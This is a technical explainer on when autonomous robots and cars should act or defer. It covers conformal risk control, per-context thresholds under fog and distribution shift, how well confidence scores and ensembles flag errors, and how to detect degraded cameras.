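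Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on 2017 image classifiers, requiring 99.9% confidence that each error limit would hold. On CIFAR-10, with ten kinds of object, a 1% error limit left 79% coverage. On the much more varied ImageNet, their better model had to decline three-quarters of the images to keep errors within 2%, and about half to keep them within 5%. Errors on fresh test images stayed within the limits. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) goes further by certifying selective risk and the share of accepted inputs together.

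### Conformal prediction and conformal risk control

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers that is likely to include the right one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes a simple version. The software scores how unusual the true answer to each calibration example is under the model, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave it. With 99 examples and a 5% error limit, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. For a new input, the set contains every answer that scores at or below the threshold.

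If the threshold is 0.9, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 10%. When a robot's model assigns 85% to "nothing coming", 12% to "cyclist" and 3% to "car", the set is {nothing coming, cyclist}. The robot should wait, because crossing would be dangerous if a cyclist were coming.

The set contains the true answer at least 95% of the time, whatever the model, as long as new inputs resemble the calibration data. A poor model produces large sets. The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as inputs. With 99 calibration examples, the rate typically varies by about 2 percentage points between calibration sets, and with 10,000 by about 0.2.

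This guarantee applies to all inputs taken together, including those on which the robot waits. In 1,000 approaches to the kerb, the set may omit the true answer 50 times. If the robot crosses on only 200 of those approaches, all 50 errors could fall among those 200, and a quarter of its crossings would be wrong.

Conformal risk control replaces the miss rate with any loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. One such loss is the fraction of a pedestrian's outline that a detector leaves out. The software picks the least cautious setting at which the average loss on n calibration examples is at most α − (1 − α)/n. The expected loss on a new input is then at most α. For a 2% limit and 1,000 examples, the calibration average can be at most 1.9%.

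If a designer set the loss to 1 when the robot crosses wrongly and 0 otherwise, the guarantee would again limit an average over all inputs, including those where the robot doesn't cross. A 2% limit would allow 20 wrong crossings in 1,000 approaches, even if the robot crossed only 100 times. The designer also can't simply use selective risk as the loss, because it can rise as the system becomes more cautious. In the ten-decision example, executing five decisions instead of seven raised selective risk from 14% to 20%.

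Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, handle both kinds of limit. For each new input, they use the calibration data to compute a number E ≥ 0 such that E times the unknown loss L averages at most 1. If the system acts only when E ≥ 1/α, its loss on those inputs is at most αEL, so the expected loss per input is at most α. To limit the average loss per executed decision, they compare the values of E across a batch of inputs, using a statistical procedure for limiting the share of false discoveries. The limit per input suits an operator who must keep total harm below a fixed amount, while the limit per executed decision is better for a robot that should cross only when crossing is safe.

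### When an average hides one context

Even a system that meets a limit on the error rate of its executed decisions can be dangerous in some contexts. Suppose a robot makes 900 crossings in clear weather, with a 1% error rate, and 100 in fog, with a 10% error rate. It makes 9 mistakes in clear weather and 10 in fog, so its overall error rate is 1.9%, which meets a 2% limit.

Raising the threshold for all conditions may not solve this. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of models on five image and text datasets. Raising the threshold improved average accuracy on all five. But when a model identified hair colour in celebrity photographs, accuracy fell for the group on which it had been least accurate. On a language task, cutting coverage to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to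 95% for the next worst.

The models had learned shortcuts. In chest X-rays, a model can learn to recognise fluid around the lung by the tube that doctors insert to drain it, and then miss the fluid in patients who have not been treated. A vehicle detector that relied on headlights could report with high confidence that a road was empty when an unlit car was approaching. Raising the confidence threshold removes low-confidence decisions, many of them correct, and leaves the high-confidence mistakes. When Jones and colleagues used a training method that made accuracy similar across groups, abstaining helped every group, but that method requires developers to know the groups during training.

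### Thresholds for each context

The direct remedy is to group the calibration data by context and use each group to set a separate threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that conformal prediction's guarantee then holds within each context. In fog, the robot would need stronger evidence to cross and would cross less often.

Each context now needs its own data. With a 5% limit, conformal prediction needs at least 19 foggy examples before it can exclude any answer, and with a 1% limit it needs 99. A bound like Geifman and El-Yaniv's needs far more. If fog accounts for 1% of crossings, a company would have to record about 34,000 crossings to collect the 342 foggy ones in the earlier example, unless it went looking for fog. Dividing fog by density and time of day multiplies the number of crossings needed.

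Some methods fit all the thresholds together, but their guarantees are still weaker for rare contexts. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a bound in which the possible shortfall in a group's guarantee is inversely proportional to how common the group is, so a context that is ten times rarer may fall ten times further short.

Dividing contexts more finely cannot produce a guarantee for each exact input. A camera image almost never repeats, so the calibration data contain no evidence about how often the model errs on that exact image. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, when inputs vary continuously, any method that provides such a guarantee under all possible conditions is no more informative than one that ignores the data. A context therefore has to be broad enough to contain many examples.

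The robot must also recognise which context it is in. Suppose it meets fog on 1,000 approaches and its weather classifier labels 200 of them clear. On the 800 labelled fog, it uses the strict threshold, crosses 400 times and makes 8 mistakes (2%). On the other 200, it uses the looser threshold, crosses 150 times and makes 15 mistakes (10%). Its overall error rate in fog is 23 in 550, or 4.2%, about twice the intended limit.

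Conformal guarantees still hold for the group labelled clear if the company sorted the calibration data with the same weather classifier the robot uses. But that group contains some fog, and its average can hide worse results in fog, as the overall average did. Sorting the calibration data by hand removes the fog from the clear group, but the robot will then apply the clear-weather threshold to any fog it mislabels as clear. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (2024) notes that separate thresholds require known group membership, and warns that conformal prediction can mislead when the data are a mixture.

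*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) partly solves the problem of groups that the system cannot observe directly by using the probability of belonging to each group, such as a 70% chance of fog. The guarantee holds only if those probabilities capture everything about group membership that affects the scores. A simpler precaution is to use the fog threshold whenever fog is plausible, but the system will then wait needlessly more often on clear days.

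### When future inputs differ from the calibration data

All these guarantees assume that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration data. In conformal prediction, for example, a new input's score must be equally likely to fall at any rank among the calibration scores. This assumption fails when a robot calibrated in summer is used in winter.

Covariate shift is a kind of distribution shift that is relatively easy to correct. The mix of inputs changes, but the relation between an input and the right answer does not. If fog rises from 10% to 30% of crossings, each foggy calibration example should count 3 times and each clear one 0.78 times. The estimated error rate in the earlier example then rises from 1.9% to 3.7%, so the threshold is no longer strict enough.

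Large weights make the estimate depend on a few examples. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that large weights may require larger calibration samples. If only 10 of 1,000 calibration examples were foggy and fog rises to 30% of cases, each of those 10 counts 30 times. By a common rule of thumb, the 1,000 weighted examples are then only as informative as about 105 unweighted ones. If none of the calibration examples were foggy, weighting them can't correct the estimate for fog.

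The weights are difficult to estimate for inputs as complex as images. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), this has limited the practical use of conformal methods under distribution shift. Its method avoids estimating the weights by capping them and adjusting the cap.

In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied whether an operator can certify both a maximum selective risk and a minimum coverage after a covariate shift. They proved that if the operator knows only an upper limit on the weights, no amount of data is enough to certify both in general. This obstacle disappears without a minimum coverage, because a system can avoid errors by hardly ever acting. If the operator knows the weights exactly, certification is possible, but halving the margin by which the system meets its requirements roughly quadruples the data needed.

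They also built a method that estimates the weights, assuming that the shift changes only the proportions of groups listed in advance. Across 1,024 simulated settings, it issued a certificate in 8, while a version given the exact weights did so in 583. Neither issued a false one. A simpler method that treated its estimates as exact showed statistically clear violations in 662 settings. When Liu and colleagues moved a question-answering system from one collection, SQuAD, to another based on news articles, their method issued no certificate. This is safer than issuing a false one, but it leaves the operator without a threshold.

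A company that keeps collecting data will want to update its threshold. An ordinary guarantee no longer holds if the company checks repeatedly and stops at a good result. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) provides a guarantee that holds at all times simultaneously, even under distribution shift if the weights that correct for the shift are known.

In a new city where drivers rarely yield, the same camera image may call for a different decision, a change that covariate shift does not describe. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that a guarantee under arbitrary shift must either assume some structure or let the system abstain on some inputs. A system that keeps its guarantee by abstaining may end up doing so most of the time in an unfamiliar city.

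Otherwise the operator has to notice the shift. Correct answers often arrive late or never, so a monitor usually has to check the inputs for changes. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes monitors that place imaginary bets against the assumption that nothing has changed and raise an alarm when their winnings grow large. One existing monitor took about nine times as long to detect a shift that began after 4,000 normal inputs. Until the alarm is raised, the system keeps acting under a guarantee that no longer applies.

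### Several actions with different dangers

A robot at the kerb often has more choices than crossing or deferring. It might edge forward for a better view, which takes a little time and does less harm if a car is coming. Each action has a cost in delay, d, and an added cost, H, if a car is coming. The robot should choose the action with the lowest average cost, d + pH:

| Action | Delay cost | Added cost if a car is coming | Best when the chance of a car is |
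|---|---|---|---|
| Cross now | 0 | 20 | Below 1.1% |
| Edge forward | 0.2 | 2 | 1.1 to 40% |
| Defer to an operator | 1 | 0 | Above 40% |

The first cut-off comes from comparing crossing with edging forward. Crossing is better when 20p < 0.2 + 2p, which gives p < 1.1%. When the robot could only cross or defer, the cut-off was 5%. Adding a safer intermediate action makes the rule for crossing stricter, because the robot gives up less by not crossing.

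This calculation minimises average loss, and well-calibrated probabilities are enough for that. An operator may instead want bad outcomes to be rare. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows how to do this by building prediction sets and choosing the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad. The guarantee is still an average over all actions, so the error rate can be low overall but high for a dangerous action. If 5 of 950 decisions to edge forward are wrong and 10 of 50 decisions to cross are wrong, the overall error rate is 1.5% but the error rate for crossing is 20%.

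Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, set a separate threshold for each action. Whichever action the system chooses, there is a 1 − α probability that the outcome is at least as good as promised. Setting thresholds by action is harder than setting them by weather, because changing a threshold also changes which inputs lead to each action. Their method adjusts all the thresholds together.

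They tested the method on chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and four actions, using a 5% limit. It was the only method to meet the limit for every action, and it made fewer critical errors than the others. It chose quarantine for 2.7% of patients, while the other methods never did. However, its prediction sets contained an average of 3.4 of the four diagnoses, slightly more than the leading alternative's 3.3. Both methods could therefore rule out very little, which shows that a guarantee of this kind can hold even when the model provides little information about most patients.

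The method of Zhu and colleagues requires a finite list of actions. To apply it to a car's top speed, a designer would have to divide the range into steps of, say, 10 km/h, and collect enough calibration data for each.

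## How well confidence scores pick out errors

Selective prediction can apply a threshold to any confidence score, but the threshold is only as useful as the score. A score can be good in one respect and poor in another, so its usefulness depends on which respect the gate relies on.

### Calibration, ranking and novelty

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. It ranks well if wrong decisions tend to receive lower scores than correct ones. It detects novelty if it drops for kinds of input that were missing from the model's training.

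Suppose a robot makes 200 decisions and gets 160 right. Each score below splits the decisions in half and gives all the decisions in each half the same confidence.

| Score | Confidence in each half | Share actually right | Average gap | Error rate when acting on the more confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 80% and 80% | 80% and 80% | 0 points | 20% (half picked at random) |
| Cautious | 85% and 75% | 85% and 75% | 0 points | 15% |
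| Overconfident | 99% and 92% | 100% and 60% | 16.5 points | 0% |

The constant and cautious scores are perfectly calibrated, but only the overconfident score lets the robot act on half of its decisions without a mistake, because all 40 errors are in the half with the lower scores. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that, in the extreme case, a model that always returns the overall frequency of each answer is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about any particular input.

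When an operator fixes coverage at 50%, only the order of the confidence scores matters, as with the risk-coverage curve. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* explains that recalibrating the scores without changing their order leaves the same decisions in the top half, and therefore the same errors.

Calibration matters when the operator sets the threshold according to how much worse an error is than a deferral, as in Chow's rule. If an error is ten times as bad, the robot should act when its chance of error is below 10%. The overconfident score implies a chance of 1% or 8%, so the robot would act on all 200 decisions, including the half with a 40% error rate. An operator with labelled test data can avoid this by choosing the threshold from observed error rates.

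Taylor and colleagues apply the same reasoning to object detection. The user chooses λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one missed object, and the software keeps a detection if its probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 9, it keeps anything rated at least 10%. If only 2% of the detections rated at 10% are correct, those detections include 49 false alarms per real object, rather than the nine the user agreed to.

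Detecting novel inputs is a different problem from detecting errors, because a model can classify an unfamiliar input correctly. A model whose only labels are "car", "cyclist" and "pedestrian" must misclassify a horse and rider, perhaps as a cyclist with high confidence. But it may correctly recognise a lime-green car even if its training data contained none. A perfect novelty detector would stop the robot in both cases, although the model is wrong only about the horse and rider.

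### How systems compute their confidence

A classifier gives each possible answer j a raw number z_j. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_j = exp(z_j/T) / Σₖ exp(z_k/T).

The temperature T is normally 1. The uncertainty scores that need the least computation come directly from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Least confidence is 1 minus the largest probability. The margin is the difference between the two largest, so a small margin means high uncertainty. Entropy, −Σ p_j ln p_j, where p_j is the probability of answer j, grows as the probability spreads over more answers.

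All three scores rank inputs identically when there are only two possible answers, but they can rank them differently when there are more. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% for one image, and 50%, 25% and 25% for another. The first image is more uncertain by margin, since its two leading answers are tied. The second is more uncertain by entropy, which is 1.04 for that image and 0.69 for the first.

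Temperature scaling, the most common way to recalibrate a network, divides its raw scores by a number T, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-back data. This can slightly change how inputs rank by confidence. Suppose one image has a single rival answer, with a raw score 1.5 below the top one, and another image has three rivals, each 3 below. At T = 1 the top answers get 82% and 87% confidence. At T = 2 they get 68% and 60%, reversing the order. Such changes seldom improve the ranking much. In tests on photographs of 100 kinds of object, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* reports that temperature scaling made confidence more accurate but left the ranking about as far from perfect as before.

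Rounding can make a confidence score worse at separating errors from correct answers. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found that when a network is very confident, the computer often rounds its probabilities to exactly 1, so the score can't rank those answers against each other. They measured ranking with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen error receives a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct answer. AUROC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. For one image classifier, calculating with 32-bit instead of 64-bit numbers lowered the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.86.

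Scores that compare several predictions for the same input take more computation. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, and Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this during use. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes a typical version, which runs each image through the network 20 times and averages the probabilities. Disagreement between the runs is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the individual runs.

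If every run of the model gives "car" and "no car" 50% each, the disagreement between runs is zero, and the uncertainty probably comes from an ambiguous image. If half the runs are certain there is a car and the other half are certain there is none, the average is still 50% each, but the disagreement is at its maximum. In theory, the model then lacks knowledge that more training data could supply. Jaeger and colleagues could not confirm this distinction in practice, because the disagreement measure showed no special advantage on new kinds of object.

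A deep ensemble averages the outputs of several independently trained networks, usually of the same design (*Asymmetric Duos*, 2025). Five networks take about five times as much computation to train and run as one. This may be too much for a robot that must decide several times a second, so it matters whether the extra networks change what the robot does.

### A test on human activities

Gaus and colleagues tested how accurate a model must be before its confidence is useful, and whether different scores lead to different decisions. They ran the tests on their activity-recognition models, which use video or wearable sensors.

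| Dataset | Kinds of activity | Test samples | Model accuracy | Accuracy at which confidence became useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTEA | 20 | 1,954 | 46% | about 33% |
| EGO4D | 7 | 1,875 | 63.5% | about 58% |
| iAssist | 8 | 6,514 | 96.5% | about 70% |

To find the values in the last column, they trained the same design on between 5% and 70% of the training data, three times for each amount. They calculated the rank correlation between uncertainty and error, which is positive when wrong answers tend to be more uncertain. They called a model competent for gating once this correlation was clearly above zero in all three runs and varied little between them. Below the accuracy at which models met this standard, the correlation was weak and inconsistent.

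These levels do not apply to other tasks. EGO4D and iAssist have almost the same number of activities, but their levels differ by 12 percentage points. A developer has to repeat the test for each new task, because a model with 60% accuracy may pass on one and fail on another.

Gaus and colleagues then compared seven scores: four from softmax probabilities, two from 30 runs of Monte Carlo dropout, and one from an ensemble of three networks. On EGO4D their AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.67. With thresholds set to give equal coverage, each of the other scores agreed with softmax entropy on at least 97.8% of decisions to act or defer. Two unrelated scores that each accept 10% of inputs would agree 82% of the time by chance, but each of these scores disagreed with softmax entropy on at most about 40 of the 1,875 test samples.

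The choice of threshold mattered far more than the choice of confidence score. Acting only on the most confident 10% of inputs cut the error rate on EGO4D from 36.5% to 19.9%, while switching from entropy to margin changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The robot was still wrong on about one in five of the inputs it acted on, whereas a perfect ranking would have let it act on 63.5% of all inputs with no errors.

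In a simulation, the researchers used the EGO4D predictions to steer a robot left, right or straight through a narrow passage. As they loosened the threshold, the collision rate rose from 0.072 to 0.352 and the average cost from 1.52 to 3.73. When the robot acted alone in 40% of cases, entropy, margin, least confidence and dropout entropy gave very similar collision rates.

The simulation is too artificial to predict collision rates on a real robot. It numbers the seven activities and assigns each to one of three directions by the remainder when its number is divided by three, so the link between activity and direction is arbitrary. If the model confuses two activities that share a direction, the simulation counts the decision as correct. It also treats each decision as independent, whereas a real robot that turns the wrong way has to make its next decision from a worse position. Still, small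 differences between scores stayed small once errors had physical consequences in the simulation.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

Gaus and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold τ that gives the lowest average cost on held-back data:

J(τ) = C_err · Risk(τ) · Cov(τ) + C_def · (1 − Cov(τ)).

C_err and C_def are the costs of an error and a deferral, Cov(τ) is coverage and Risk(τ) is selective risk.

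If a deferral carries a penalty of 1 and an error a penalty of 4, the EGO4D figures give an average penalty of 4 × 0.365 = 1.46 per decision for acting on everything. Acting only on the most confident 10% and deferring the rest gives 4 × 0.199 × 0.1 + 0.9 = 0.98, slightly less than the 1 for never acting. If the penalty for an error is 2, acting on everything gives the lowest average, 0.73. If it is 20, acting on the most confident 10% gives 1.30, so the robot should not act at all.

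Among these three policies, the 10% gate is therefore the best only if an error is between about 2.6 and 5 times as bad as a deferral. Other thresholds would widen the range in which gating is best, but it stays narrow when confidence scores rank errors poorly. A wrong road crossing is far more than five times as bad as a needless wait, so a robot with confidence scores like these should leave every crossing decision to someone else.

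Like Chow's rule, the formula gives every deferral the same penalty and doesn't account for failures of the fallback. When the researchers varied the penalty for an error from half to 20 times that for a deferral, the best threshold moved from accepting everything to deferring most decisions. They leave the user to work out these penalties.

### Corrupted recordings and new activities

The researchers also damaged the test recordings by deleting frames, shuffling them or adding noise. They kept the threshold that had given 80% coverage on undamaged recordings. With half the frames missing, the gate cut the error rate on iAssist from 3.5% to 0.1%. The error rate on GTEA, where the model was least accurate, stayed at 56%.

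On EGO4D the error rate fell from about 39% to 11.5%, but the paper does not give the coverage for that figure. Even if every deferred answer had been wrong, the robot could have acted on at most 69% of the inputs, so coverage was below 80%. It was probably far lower, since the most confident 10% of undamaged inputs still had an error rate of 19.9%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the robot deferring on almost every input, which is safe but not very useful.

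The scores were much worse at detecting new activities. When the researchers left a fifth of the activities out of training, the AUROC was 0.49 on iAssist, 0.42 on GTEA and 0.35 on EGO4D, where confidence was higher for the unseen activities. Reversing the score would not help in general, because it would have failed when the researchers instead left out the rarest EGO4D activities, for which the AUROC was 0.67.

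### What earlier benchmarks found

Work before the study by Gaus and colleagues had already found that simple scores do well and had provided evidence for ensembles. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared methods on images, text and online advertising data, including photographs with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion grew, whichever method they used. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary photographs but did not stay accurate on heavily distorted ones.

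Ensembles of ten networks performed best overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better under medium or heavy distortion, so size alone did not explain the benefit.

In 2022, Jaeger and colleagues compared methods that different research groups had tested separately. They measured the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all thresholds, so a method could score well by making fewer errors or by assigning lower confidence to the errors it made. No method beat a simple softmax score, with or without dropout, across the realistic range of failures.

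Methods designed to detect novelty did best mainly when the new images were very different from the training data. One such method measures how far an image is from the training images in the network's internal representation. On wildlife photographs of familiar species, its average error rate was 18.8%, against 8.6% for softmax. But on digits that the researchers had left out of training, its rate was 12.4%, against 14.7% for softmax.

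The best score in such a comparison can still be poor. For a network trained on ten kinds of object, the average error rate with the softmax score rose from 0.6% on ordinary photographs to 9.3% on distorted ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* also found that rankings were further from perfect as distortion increased.

Later work also shows that methods about equally good at detecting their own errors can differ in how well they detect unfamiliar inputs. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) compares an ensemble of five networks with a method that runs a single network once. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the ensemble scored 99.3 at detecting its own misclassifications and the single network scored 99.2. The ensemble scored 84.8 at detecting images of house numbers, which neither had seen in training, and the single network scored 91.6.

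### Street scenes

A car's vision system needs more detail than one label per image. In semantic segmentation, a model labels every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. Panoptic segmentation, which is harder, also separates individual objects, such as two cars parked side by side. In *U-SEG*, Smith and Ferrie (2026) tested both tasks on real and simulated street scenes, with 39 ways of producing predictions.

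Averaging predictions over slightly altered copies of an image, such as flipped ones, was often a good way to detect failures in semantic segmentation. For panoptic segmentation, an ordinary single prediction was usually best, and no combination of dataset and network gave a reliable improvement. When Smith and Ferrie trained a model on real streets and tested it on simulated ones, or the reverse, absolute performance collapsed, even where a score that needed more computation still beat one that needed less.

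The researchers also used predictions from the preceding video frames as a kind of ensemble. This was very good at revealing objects that suddenly appeared, but the test favoured it because they had added the strange objects only to the final frame. A real obstacle usually stays in view for several frames, so the earlier predictions would contain it too.

A confidence score that ranks predictions better overall doesn't guarantee fewer errors at the coverage (the share of predictions kept) that a car will use. In *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored predicted regions, such as a patch labelled "car", and counted a region as a failure if it overlapped no real object of that class. One score ranked the regions slightly better overall than another, with an AUROC of 0.8420 against 0.8375. Yet when each score was used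 to keep 90% of the regions in every image, the one with the higher AUROC let through slightly more failures, 24.7% against 24.5%.

AUROC covers the entire ranking, while a gate uses only a single threshold. The AUROC also pooled all regions, whereas the failure rate gave each image equal weight. The difference is tiny, but it shows why an engineer should compare scores at the intended coverage. With either score, almost a quarter of the accepted regions were still wrong by this measure.

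For a moving car, confidence must also rise early enough for the car to respond. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) tracks a simulated car's confidence in a stop sign as the car approaches it. In heavy rain with the sign partly hidden, confidence stayed low for longer and then jumped, and the predictions varied widely. If the car treated the sign as real only once confidence was high, it might react too late to stop. A safer rule would slow the car as soon as a stop sign became plausible.

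### Robots that give no probabilities

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Many of these models generate continuous movements without assigning probabilities to them, so they have no softmax score. One alternative is to generate several movements for the same input and measure how much they vary, but they may vary only because there are several good ways to do the job.

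In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) make small random changes to a model's weights and measure how much its movements change. In simulated tasks that differed from the training data, this measure predicted failures better than repeated sampling. It was also competitive on a real robot handling an unfamiliar object.

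Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, measure how far the model's internal representation of a situation lies from those of its training demonstrations. If there were only one demonstration, at distance d, the uncertainty would be approximately

u = 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²),

where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades. At the demonstration itself u is close to 0. It is 0.63 at distance ℓ and 0.98 at distance 2ℓ. With many demonstrations, the calculation also allows for overlap between them.

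The method needs only one model and identified tasks that the robot would fail about as well as disagreement between two separately trained models did. Its fastest version took up to 50 times less computing time to score a situation. Keller and colleagues also found a weakness in the benchmark that they and earlier researchers had used, which is that results on it depend mainly on whether a score distinguishes tasks that the training covered well from those it did not. Chance variation in the outcome of each attempt makes it hard to tell whether the score can also rank situations within a task.

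If a score only detects that dishwashers are unfamiliar, an operator cannot use it to predict which of 100 attempts to load one will fail. Keller and colleagues therefore made controlled changes to the camera view, instruction or robot position within the same task. One version of their score was better than the two-model ensemble at identifying which of these situations to hand to a stronger model. The stronger model had trained on the same kinds of change, so handing over to a person or a less prepared model might have helped less.

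*Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) warns that averaging uncertainty over an entire attempt can hide a brief spike just before a failure. Suppose an attempt has 200 steps, with uncertainty of 0.9 for five consecutive steps and 0.1 for the rest. Its average is 0.12, lower than that of a harmless attempt with a steady 0.15. If each attempt is instead scored by its highest average over five consecutive steps, the scores are 0.9 and 0.15, and the dangerous attempt ranks as more uncertain. To stop before the failure, a robot would have to calculate this score while it is moving.

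### Why studies disagree about ensembles

Studies that favour ensembles often count benefits that Gaus and colleagues did not measure. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), an ensemble classified 95.2% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 93.6% for Monte Carlo dropout. Higher accuracy means fewer errors when every input is accepted, even if the confidence scores are no better at ranking inputs. Gaus and colleagues' agreement figure is based only on which inputs are accepted under each score, so it does not reflect gains in accuracy.

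Test conditions also differ. Gaus and colleagues compared their seven scores on undamaged recordings, while the ensembles of Ovadia and colleagues did better than other methods mainly on heavily distorted images. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* reports a similar pattern. Under the strongest distortion, the ensemble and dropout were both right about 58% of the time, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.21 for the ensemble and 0.25 for dropout. Better calibration helps when the threshold is based on how bad each outcome would be, but it does not necessarily change which inputs the robot accepts at a given coverage.

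The members of an ensemble must also differ enough to make different mistakes. Gaus and colleagues used three networks, while Ovadia and colleagues used ten in their main tests. Networks adapted from one large pretrained model tend to remain similar, according to *Asymmetric Duos*, and this limits how much averaging them helps. Training each member on a different part of the data creates more variety, but does not necessarily improve error detection. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) found that such ensembles detected failures in image segmentation less well than networks trained on the same data from different random starting points.

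The benefit of ensembles also depends on the type of data. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined networks that classify linked items, such as web pages. Ensembles raised the probability given to the right answer by less than 1%, compared with roughly 20% in standard image tests. The improvement came with better accuracy, so it was not clear evidence of better uncertainty estimates.

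*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a clear benefit from ensembles in a different task, predicting how well a model will drive. The method weights the model's errors on recorded data by uncertainty. Replacing dropout with an ensemble raised the correlation with driving performance from 0.69 to 0.80. A developer can run this evaluation overnight on a large computer, where the extra computation matters much less than it does on a moving robot.

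## Detecting that sensors have degraded

A detector's confidence scores apply only to the objects it finds, so they give little warning when sun or fog stops it from finding anything. A system can also look for poor sensing by examining the raw images, comparing one sensor with another, watching for objects that vanish without cause, or checking its detections against a map or weather report.

### An empty road and an unseen one

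Suppose a delivery robot is about to cross a road, and there is a 5% chance that a car is approaching. In clear weather the robot's camera misses 1% of such cars, so if it detects nothing, the chance that one is coming falls to about 0.05%. In fog so thick that the camera misses 60% of cars, the chance after detecting nothing is about 3.1%, roughly 58 times as high. The detector outputs the same empty list in both cases, so the robot needs an estimate of how much its camera is missing to tell them apart.

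One solution is to divide the road ahead into patches and label each one free, occupied or unknown. The software marks a patch as free only on positive evidence, such as a clear view of the tarmac or a laser pulse that crossed the patch and bounced off something behind it. In glare or fog, many patches become unknown, and the car must allow for something being there. A simple cruise control instead treats the road as free when it detects nothing. If it is following a lorry at 80 km/h with its target speed set to 110 and glare hides the lorry, it speeds up.

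### Checking the image itself

Dirt on a lens usually stays in the same part of the image while the scenery moves, so software can look for patches that don't change as the car drives. It can also check for overexposed areas. Many cameras record brightness on a scale from 0 to 255. If a low sun pushes part of the image to 255, a white van and a pedestrian there produce the same number, and no later processing can separate them, so the software can label that part of the view unknown.

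These checks can pass an image taken in thin, even fog, because the lens is clean and the brightness is normal. A test for low contrast would catch more fog, but it might also flag a snowy field under a white sky.

Blockage checks can miss an obstruction that a person could easily see. Tesla's Actually Smart Summon lets a user move a car around a car park by phone. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) describes two crashes in which snow partly or fully covered the forward cameras. The software did not detect the blockage, and the cars hit parked vehicles. Both users could have seen the obstruction in the app's camera view, but neither stopped the car. In January 2025 Tesla released four software updates to improve its blockage checks, including two to detect snow or condensation that the software had been missing.

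Condensation may remain a problem in Tesla's other features. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that moisture can form between the lens and its outer cover, and that the system sometimes fails to detect it. This is Electrek's own claim, and it is openly critical of Tesla.

### Comparing sensors

Radar works at much longer wavelengths than a camera, so it passes through fog and dust that scatter visible light. A car can estimate its camera's detection rate by using the radar's detections as a substitute for knowing what was really on the road. If radar normally tracks 40 vehicles in a few minutes and the camera detects 38 of them, the camera's detection rate is about 95%. If the camera later detects only 24 of 40, its rate has fallen to about 60%, and the car can slow down before the camera misses something important.

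The estimate is reliable only if the two sensors miss different things. Suppose there were 50 vehicles, including 10 motorcycles that neither sensor detected. The camera still matches 38 of the radar's 40 detections, which suggests that it detects 95% of vehicles, when it actually detects 76%. Several cameras are an even weaker check on one another, since fog affects them all.

When radar and another sensor disagree, either may be at fault. For example, an echo from a metal bridge can make radar report an obstacle that isn't there. The Boeing 737 MAX switches off MCAS when its sensors disagree, but a car can't simply switch off the function that depends on its sensors. It needs a rule for which sensor to rely on, or a limit on what it does that is safe whichever one is wrong.

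### Checking for changes over time

A vehicle 50 metres ahead can't disappear in a tenth of a second. If tracked objects keep vanishing when nothing is blocking the view, sensing has probably got worse. A system can also record how far away it first detects each oncoming car. If the usual distance is 150 metres and the last ten cars first appeared at about 60, its sensing range has probably shrunk.

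This method misses objects that the system never detected, because there is no track to break. It also misses degradation that was present from the start. A car that starts a trip with a film of dirt on its lens may detect everything consistently late, with no change during the trip to reveal the problem.

### Using maps and weather data

A map shows where signs and lane markings should be, so a car can check how many of them it detects. Software can calculate the sun's position from the time and the car's location. If the sun is low and the road points towards it, the software can predict glare before the camera faces the sun. Weather stations can also warn of fog in advance.

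Maps and weather reports do not show dust from a ploughed field or a lorry on a gravel verge, and fog can fill a valley between two weather stations. Outside sources are most useful for conditions that cover a wide area or follow a timetable, such as the position of the sun. Road signs are large and reflective, so a camera that finds all of them may still miss a pedestrian in dark clothes.

### Tesla's switch to cameras alone

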